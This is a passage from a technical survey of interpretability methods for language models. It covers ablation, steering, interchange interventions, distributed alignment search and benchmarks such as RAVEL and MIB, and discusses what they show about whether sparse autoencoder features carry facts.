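| The feature plays a role in the mechanism | Features that are active together, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Inputs that differ in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible routes |
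| The feature gives control over a task | A few chosen examples | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A successful ablation is moderate evidence that a feature plays a role in the mechanism. Stronger evidence requires prompts that differ in the relevant content, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and a check of how the edit reaches the output. Good results on task control do not strengthen the evidence for a claim about mechanism. The table has no row for storage, and none of its tests would show whether a feature's own weights hold a fact.

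### Why a failed ablation does not show disuse

If ablating a feature changes nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not use it. But the model may have a second way to reach the same answer. Suppose feature a is active for the Eiffel Tower and feature b for Parisian monuments, that both have an activity of 1 on a passage about the tower, and that a later layer computes

score for "Paris" = 6 − 4 · ReLU(1 − a − b)

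ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the score is 6 when both features are on. The possible ablations give these results:

| Edit | a | b | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Ablate a | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Ablate b | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Restoring either feature after ablating both brings the score back to 6, so each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. An experimenter who ablated one feature at a time would see no change in the score and wrongly conclude that neither matters. Gradients would not reveal this mistake. With both features on, 1 − a − b is −1, where ReLU is flat, so a small change in a or b has no effect and both attributions are zero.

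One remedy is to ablate features together, but if 300 features are active on a token, there are 44,850 possible pairs alone. Researchers can reduce the number by testing only features with similar directions or similar activation records. They can also ablate a large group and restore its members one at a time.

Redundancy of this kind exists before anyone edits the model, whereas in *self-repair*, later parts of the model respond to the ablation by contributing more. Some of this can happen automatically, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each module reads it. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 4 along different axes, the model rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and a later layer adds the two entries and multiplies by 10. The rescaled vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 14, of which the second feature contributes 8. If we ablate the second feature, the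 vector (3, 0) is rescaled to (1, 0) and the score is 10. The score drops by only 4 instead of 8 because rescaling raises the first feature's contribution from 6 to 10. A later layer could also have learned to supply an answer only when the stream does not yet contain one.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested ablation on very simple features, each tied to a single word and its variants. They identified these features by finding directions that closely matched the vector for one word in the model's vocabulary. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active in a collection of web text and measured the change in the word's logit. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activity. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 tests,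 each covering one layer of one model with one set of SAEs.

Removing a direction that points towards a word tends to lower that word's score, so some effect was to be expected. To control for this, Cho and colleagues also compared the features with others whose directions matched word vectors equally well. The difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

But many of the effects were small. Ablating features for numbers lowered the logit by 0.52 on average and ablating those for function words lowered it by 0.22, but ablating those for proper nouns, which matter most for facts, lowered it by only 0.07. Only 13% of the proper-noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Effects also grew with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, they were 13 to 30 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active,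 whether or not its word was the right continuation, so the results do not show that a model needs its "Paris" feature to name the capital of France.

After each ablation, Cho and colleagues read the word's rank from the edited activations with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features with the Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62–71% with the Gemma Scope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues call this "recovery", but no later layer has run at that point, so it cannot be self-repair. Either the rest of the stream already promoted the word, or the feature had contributed little to its rank.

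The main experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the base models could account for some or all of the gap, although the abstract presents it as a difference between SAEs on the same base model. The comparison is cleaner on Gemma 3 1B, where the figure was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with another set of SAEs. The choice of SAE seems to matter, so a failed ablation may reflect how an SAE divided the content among its features. If an SAE has eleven features for San Francisco, ablating one may do little even if the model relies heavily on what they represent together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to steering through *neighbor integration*, and reports better results from combining similar features than from choosing features by their statistical scores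 alone.

### Why successful steering does not confirm a label

The best-known steering experiment is Golden Gate Claude. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to a high value. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge.

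This is excellent evidence for an effect claim, and it fits the feature's label. Researchers also use steering to check labels more generally. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that a label based on activations may reflect peculiarities of the texts, as with the BERT neuron described earlier, whereas successful steering would confirm the true label. Steering does add a different kind of evidence, but the prompts for a steering test are also a selection of texts, so a mistaken label can go unnoticed in the same way.

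In layer 29 of Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model wrote about a coffin, but when they steered the feature strongly in the negative direction, the model used words such as "casket" instead. If they had tested only prompts about drinks, the model would presumably have stopped mentioning coffee, and the label would have appeared correct.

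Another feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". Negative steering removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings, which has nothing to do with hazards or influential experiences. Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings and did not measure how common they are. They also found features whose labels matched both their activity and their effects, including one for regret and mourning that turned cheerful prompts into sad stories.

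Steering has another weakness as evidence about facts, since the rest of the model can supply facts that the feature does not contain. Amplifying an Eiffel Tower feature may well make the model write about Paris, whether the feature contains the tower's location or only identifies the tower and later layers retrieve the city. The steered text may even include the tower's height and builder, but we would not infer that the feature contains all these facts. An edit can also succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

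### Features that respond and features that promote

A feature's label usually describes the input, while steering tests the feature's effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined whether a feature's label matches this effect. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly promote particular tokens.

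To score a feature, they first apply the logit lens to its direction and list the 20 tokens that it would promote most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

S_out = P(steered) − P(unedited), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

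Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size. A score near 1 means amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the listed tokens.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school" as if it had just read "primary", so the feature affected the output by changing what the model treated as its input. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering made the model write fluent sentences about hair, although the tokens that most activated the feature were not on its list of words for hair.

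Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third. This makes sense because a model reads one token and has to predict the next. A late feature that promotes "hair" should be active just before the word, perhaps on "her", so the passages that activate it most could be a poor guide to what it does. Features in the middle layers had low input and output scores. This may only mean that they do not correspond to particular words, since both scores depend on a list of tokens.

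For the Eiffel Tower, a feature active on the tower's name and a feature that promotes "Paris" could therefore be entirely separate.

Liu and Deng also compare features' encoder weights and decoder directions with the model's own weights to find which tokens each feature responds to and which it promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that respond to tokens were common in the first third of the layers, and features that promote tokens became common towards the end, consistent with Arad and colleagues' findings for Gemma. In the Gemma models, which use the same vectors to represent input and output tokens, Liu and Deng found token-related features mainly in the early and late layers with both comparisons.

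Liu and Deng also calculated how a feature affects attention in the next layer. Each attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position and takes more information from the positions that match. A feature can change the query or key at its position without corresponding to any recognisable token. Liu and Deng ablated features that they had calculated to have these effects, together with matched controls. For features that shape queries, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the control, depending on the layer and model. For features that shape keys, it was 9 to 37 times as large.

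A feature that directs attention to a subject could easily be mistaken for one that contains a fact about it. Suppose a feature makes the last position in a question attend to the name "Eiffel Tower". Ablating it would make "Paris" less likely because the last position would no longer attend to the name, but the feature would contain nothing about the tower's location. Testing the feature on other landmarks or looking at the attention pattern would help reveal this.

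### Label scores and steering scores

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared labels and steering on a larger scale. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score was the labels' accuracy in a detection test like those described earlier. The steering score measured how well steering with the features brought the labelled concepts into the model's answers.

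They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ_b, which (ignoring ties) is the share of pairs of SAEs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

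Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence about the next token. For Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. After selection, they report a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and usefulness, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the two are even less closely related among the best steering features.

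That conclusion is stronger than the result. The second correlation compares each SAE's overall interpretability score with the percentage by which selection improved its steering, not the labels of the selected features with how well those features steer. An SAE that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if SAEs with better labels still steered better after selection. The study shows that label scores predict steering only weakly, but it leaves open whether well-labelled features steer better than badly labelled ones within a selected set.

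### AxBench and the reply to it

The usefulness of SAE features for steering came into dispute in 2025, when *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other ways of controlling a model. Each test used 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept, and a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

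SAE features did badly. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Arad and colleagues later tested SAE features on the same benchmark and removed those with low output scores. These are some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
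| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, tested by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, tested by Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against Wu and colleagues' figures. Their own run without selection scored higher than Wu and colleagues' did, and selection improved on that score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The selected features also cover only some of the concepts, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all of them.

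In a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAE features steered poorly there because they were badly labelled. They labelled features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, choosing features whose activity matched a tag with high precision and recall. They also required a minimum output score, kept the best 50 matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With this procedure, SAE features for several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

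The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. The concepts were simpler than those in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them. The method also picked concepts that had a matching SAE feature, while LoRA had to learn whatever concept it was given. The reply therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE is likely to have a good feature for any given concept.

When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output score and chose features by their activity alone, steering became only slightly worse. This surprised them, since correlation does not guarantee causation. The result suggests that a carefully tested claim about what a feature responds to can be a useful guide to its effects. AxBench's low scores may therefore partly reflect poor labels. For example, a feature that is active on "primary" and makes the model write "school" has an effect, but it scores badly on the concept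 "primary".

A decisive winner on AxBench would not show what features contain. Prompting scores highest, and a prompt is not a feature. A feature can also carry content in ordinary computation but be useless for steering because other features carry the same content. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the usefulness of information depends entirely on the goal, though what it represents stays the same. Some researchers amplify a model's information about a text's language to make the model answer in that language. Others delete this information from text embeddings so that a search engine matches documents by meaning across languages.

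## Testing whether a feature carries a fact by swapping it between prompts

Swapping a feature's value between prompts tests a more specific prediction than ablating the feature does. Suppose a feature encodes which landmark a passage is about. If we run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" but set the feature to its value on "The Colosseum is in", the model should answer "Rome". An ablation tests only whether "Paris" becomes less likely. Many kinds of disturbance can have that effect, which is why ablations need so many controls, but general damage would rarely make one particular other city the most likely answer.

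Several features that could pass an ablation test fail the swap test. A feature for well-known entities has about the same value in both landmark prompts, as does a feature that directs attention to the subject's name, so swapping either one changes little. A dormant direction has the same value in both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing.

A successful swap therefore comes close to establishing the carrying claim, because it tests both of the steps that the claim requires. (When researchers swap many directions together, the edit can still work by a route the model does not normally use.)

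### Swapping one step of a calculation

Researchers call this kind of edit an *interchange intervention*. It needs a *base* prompt, a *source* prompt that supplies the new value, and a hypothesis about what the value represents. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, illustrates it with addition. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, and certain features hold the carried digit.

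- The base prompt is 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the model carries 1 and answers 42.
- The source prompt is 30 + 47. Since 0 + 7 = 7, it carries 0 and answers 77.
- We run the base prompt again, with the carry features set to their values from the source prompt.
- The last digit should still be 2, but the first should now be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted answer is 32.

This would be strong evidence because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums. If the features held the source prompt's final answer instead of the carry, the model would output 77.

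Real models did badly on this test. With the best method and layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer for 65% of pairs and Gemma 2 2B for 44%. Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's score no better than chance. The features may have been the wrong ones, or the models may not carry digits at all. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computes the last digit of a sum and its approximate size along separate paths.

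Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, illustrate the test with Toronto and Tokyo. If a set of features carries the fact that Toronto is in Canada, then setting those features to the values they take in a prompt about Tokyo should make the model output Japan as Toronto's country.

But "Japan" is weaker evidence than 32 was, because it is also the right answer for Tokyo. If we replaced the whole activation at "Toronto", the model would answer as if the prompt were about Tokyo. To find out whether the features carry the country in particular, we also have to check that the model's other answers about Toronto stay the same. For example, it should still say that Toronto is in North America after the swap.

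### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

The hypothesis behind a swap is a small *causal model*, a set of variables and rules for how they depend on one another. In the addition example, the variables are the digits, the carry and the answer. The causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if it correctly predicts how the network behaves under edits. Changing the carry in the causal model and swapping the matching features in the network should then always give the same answer.

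Researchers measure how nearly this is true with *interchange accuracy*:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ [ H(b, X ← X(s)) = N(b, F ← F(s)) ]

The sum is over n pairs of a base prompt b and a source prompt s. H is the causal model, X is one of its variables, N is the network, and F is the set of features that supposedly matches X. The arrow means that X or F takes its value from the source prompt. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so a network that gives the predicted answer on 160 of 200 pairs scores 0.8.

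The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the predicted answer matches the original for half the pairs, an edit that does nothing will score 0.5. Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs where the unedited model gets either prompt wrong, so their scores provide evidence about how a model reaches correct answers but little about its mistakes.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. But researchers can test only a sample of prompts, and even a perfect score on those may not show what the activations represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that judged whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". Part of its activations perfectly matched a variable for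 the entailment relation, but the researchers found they could break that part down into representations of the individual words. Similarly, features that seem to carry the Eiffel Tower's location might only identify the tower, and the two possibilities would give the same results on questions about location.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention requires researchers to know which features to swap. The same 2023 paper introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds them by training. DAS looks for k directions in activation space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. These directions form the rows of a matrix R. If b and s now stand for the activations on the base and source prompts, the edited activation is

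b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb and Rs are the components of the base and source activations along the chosen directions. Rᵀ turns the difference between them back into a change in the activation. The result matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along all directions perpendicular to them.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and R has the single row (0.6, 0.8). Let b = (3, 1) and s = (1, 5).

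- The base component is Rb = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.
- The source component is Rs = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6.
- The edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so b′ = (4.2, 2.6).

The new component is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4.6, the same as the source's. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), both b and b′ have a component of −1.8.

R starts out random. For each training pair, the researchers perform the swap and adjust R by gradient descent to make the causal model's predicted answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed. Standard DAS requires trial and error to find a suitable k, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

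Like a probe, DAS learns from labelled examples, but it relies on the network's later layers to produce the answer instead of a separate classifier. A direction that those layers don't use can't improve its results. DAS can still overfit, though. With 164 directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions, R has about 670,000 entries, enough to fit the particular cities in the training data, so it is important to test on new cities.

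### RAVEL's two demands

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned the Toronto problem into a benchmark. It includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, as well as four other kinds of entity, such as Nobel laureates and verbs. A method has to find features for one attribute that meet two demands:

- *Cause*: after a swap, the model's answer about that attribute changes to the source entity's value.
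- *Isolation*: its answers about the entity's other attributes stay the same.

The overall score is the average of the two. To see how this works, suppose we want to test a set of "country" features with Paris as the base city. We take values from ten source cities that differ from Paris in every attribute, and ask four questions after each swap. These numbers are invented:

| Question about Paris | Required answer | Correct answers out of 10 |
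|---|---|---|
| Country | The source city's country | 8 |
| Continent | Europe | 9 |
| Language | French | 4 |
| Time zone | Paris's time zone | 8 |

The cause score is 0.8 and the isolation score is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7, so the overall score, which is their average, is 0.75. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, and one that replaced every attribute of Paris with the source city's would score 1 on cause and 0 on isolation. Both would score 0.5 overall, so 0.75 should be judged against a baseline of 0.5.

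In this example, the features clearly affect the model's answers about language. They might carry the language as well as the country, or the model might work out the language from the country. In the second case, a model that places Paris in Japan should also say that its people speak Japanese, and the isolation demand would count this against the features even if they carried only the country. The demand assumes a causal model in which each attribute is a separate variable, and that may not be true of the network.

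Huang and colleagues found that some attributes were hard to separate in Llama 2 7B. When they trained DAS only on the cause demand, swapping a city's continent features also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Adding the isolation demand to the training separated most attributes much better, but country and language remained entangled, as did latitude and longitude.

Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers trying to identify concepts can't test whether two properties vary independently unless they observe cases where one changes without the other. Countries with several languages could provide such cases. For example, Montreal and Toronto are both in Canada but have different main languages.

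### SAE features, neurons and DAS on factual attributes

Chaudhary and Geiger used RAVEL to test four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. They kept only 40 cities, for which the model gave the correct country and continent. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select which features to swap, aiming to change a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. They did the same with "neurons", here meaning individual entries of the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons described earlier.

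On the two layers they report in detail, DAS scored 94–96%, neurons 71–73%, and the best SAE 70–73%. The other three SAEs scored between 39% and 64%. Some of these differences reflect information the SAEs lost. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 1 with one SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, the model got only about half of the cities right. With the best SAE's reconstruction, it got 95% right.

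The neuron score is also less impressive than it looks, because the mask swapped about 88% of the activation's entries to change the country. The country changed as required in 96–97% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46–49%. Even DAS swapped 67% to 76% of its directions to change the country, which is more than 500 of the 768 dimensions. Its high scores are therefore evidence that a large subspace carries the country separately from the continent, but not that a single feature does. The training and test pairs also came from the same 40 cities, so the scores may not hold for other cities.

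The larger RAVEL study tested DAS on new entities. The version trained on both demands scored 60%, compared with 49% for SAE features and about 40% for swapping the whole activation. That version scored 66% on familiar entities with new prompts. But the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had only 16,384 features each, and because Huang and colleagues selected the relevant features with a linear classifier instead of training on swaps.

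MIB made the comparison fairer. It used larger public SAEs for newer models and trained the masks for neurons and SAE features on the results of swaps. The table gives the interchange accuracy in percent for three attributes of cities, using each method's best layer:

| What the swap replaces | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Gemma 2 2B: country | Gemma 2 2B: language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Llama 3.1 8B: country | Llama 3.1 8B: language |
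|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%. Swapping SAE features worked reasonably well for continents. For countries, it worked no better than swapping the whole activation in Gemma and only slightly better in Llama. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose, although the two are practically tied on two of Gemma's three attributes.

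DAS has an advantage because it can use any direction and is trained on the attribute being tested, while an SAE learns a general dictionary without reference to that attribute. The comparison shows that the activations contain directions that separate these attributes better than any set of SAE features the mask could find, but it does not show that SAE features carry no factual information. Even DAS was far from perfect on countries, so either the relevant directions are hard to find or the models do not keep the country entirely separate from other attributes.

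MIB's organisers later invited new methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains over the earlier results from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the features. These gains suggest that linear directions may miss some of the structure, although a flexible enough function can make almost any network appear to match almost any causal model.

SAEs have done better on another task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They built a reference set of features by averaging the activations for each name and position, and tested how well SAE features could change the same information. Some SAEs trained on sentences of this kind were about as effective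 as the reference features. However, the prompt supplies the names, so the result concerns facts in the context, not facts the model learned during training.

Makelov and colleagues also criticise tests like RAVEL for relying on attributes that make sense to people but may not match the variables the model uses. They chose their attributes from an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 small performs the task. To test factual recall this way, researchers would need some idea of the intermediate steps before deciding what to swap.

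### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

To find candidate features, they used a *replacement model*, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, in which a *cross-layer transcoder* replaces the original MLPs. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP does, using sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to later layers. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

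The researchers traced how features influenced one another on the Dallas prompt and grouped those with related meanings. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas. The Texas features and a group of features that promote naming a capital then raised the score for "Austin".

These groups were hypotheses about the original model, so the researchers tested them in that model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. This result fits the hypothesis, but we can't predict from the inhibition which of the 49 other state capitals the model should name.

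For a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The activation evidence left open whether later layers use the Texas features. The swap shows that later layers can use the state to choose its capital. It also suggests that the Texas features alone do not contain the fact that Austin is the capital, since the rest of the model could produce the right capital for California when given California features.

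One weakness of the experiment is that it was not a strict interchange intervention. The researchers set the Texas features to negative values and chose how strongly to activate the replacements, instead of copying the exact values from the Oakland prompt. Another weakness is that some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features represented something other than a US state.

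The other weakness is that "Sacramento" was also the answer to the Oakland prompt. If some of the "California" features actually promoted "Sacramento", the swap would have given the same result. A stricter test would take the features from a prompt with a different answer, such as one asking for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. If the model still answered "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, the features would be much more likely to carry the state. RAVEL and MIB include source prompts of this kind, which mention a city but ask about a different attribute or contain no question.

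Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the route through Texas is not the only one. The swap does not measure how much each route contributes in the unedited model.

### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement model only approximates the original model. It does not explain why attention moves information from one position to another, because it takes the original's attention patterns as fixed. Researchers also cannot interpret its *error nodes*, which stand in for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among those successes.

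A transcoder can also match a model's behaviour while misrepresenting its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial network whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step connections, which the usual sparsity penalties favoured. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. Because this error makes multi-step computations look like single-step ones, if it occurred in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the direct connection from Dallas to Austin would be more doubtful than the two-step route.

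The "Sacramento" result is less vulnerable to these problems because it comes from the original model. But some of the effects that Lindsey and colleagues measured on other features agree with the graph automatically, because their procedure holds earlier layers at the values set by the edit. They therefore regard changes in the model's final output as the most important check.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the replacement model altogether. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using its actual MLP neurons, which they argue are a better basis for such work than the entries of an MLP's output. On a test of grammatical agreement between subjects and verbs, about 200 of these neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, about as few units as SAE features required. (MIB's neurons were entries of the residual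 stream, so its results do not settle how well MLP neurons would do on factual attributes.)

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used the Instruct version of the model, which is tuned for chat, and found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the answer. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had identified, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activity of each group by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

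This supports the two-step account in a different model and without a transcoder's errors. But the account predicts only the type of answer that multiplying the neurons' activity will produce, as it did for inhibition in Claude. Swapping in another state's neurons would be a stricter test. The researchers also changed the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this made the model answer with the state instead of the capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin".

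## When an edit works by a route the model does not normally use

A successful swap suggests that a direction carries some content, because its value differs between the prompts and the difference affects later layers. But one part of the direction can differ between the prompts while another part affects later layers. Suppose an activation has two entries. The *ignored* entry is 1 on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −1 on "The Colosseum is in", but no later layer uses it. The *dormant* entry is 0 on all ordinary text, but a later layer adds ten times its value to the score for "Paris". The activations for the two prompts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the model gets its answers by some other route.

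Now we patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2.

- The Eiffel Tower activation has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the Colosseum activation has one of −1/√2.
- The edit adds the difference, √2, times v, which is (1, 1).
- The edited activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The dormant entry is now 1, so the score for "Paris" rises by 10. The prompts differ in the ignored entry, and the patch carried that difference into the dormant entry, which affects the score. Patching either entry alone would not change the score, and neither would patching the whole activation, because the dormant entry is 0 on both prompts.

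Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an *interpretability illusion* and argue that DAS is prone to it because its training rewards any edit that produces the predicted answer. MLPs have many dimensions that such edits can use. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity never reach the rest of the model. Some of these probably vary with any information that an earlier layer has put into the stream.

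### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the two-name sentences described earlier, in which John gives something away and GPT-2 small has to predict the recipient, "Mary", whose name has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS to find a single direction for name position in that MLP's neuron activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

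The table shows how much of the model's lead for the correct name each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead.

| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the part ignored by the three attention heads that mainly use the name position, so DAS can also find directions that the model does use.

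The test sentences had new names, objects and wording, so overfitting does not explain the result. The effect also does not require the MLP to have learned anything. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, they found a direction with a stronger effect than before.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Copying the activation along one MLP direction from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. They also showed that some permanent edits to an MLP's weights closely resemble such patches, so editing a layer can change a fact that the layer never stored.

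### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Their main technical objection concerns the test that removes a direction's ignored part. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes

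output = 2 × (second entry) + (third entry)

The output is therefore x, and it comes from the third entry. If we patch this entry from x = 5 into x = 1, we get the correct output, 5. Removing the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives only 1.8. The genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

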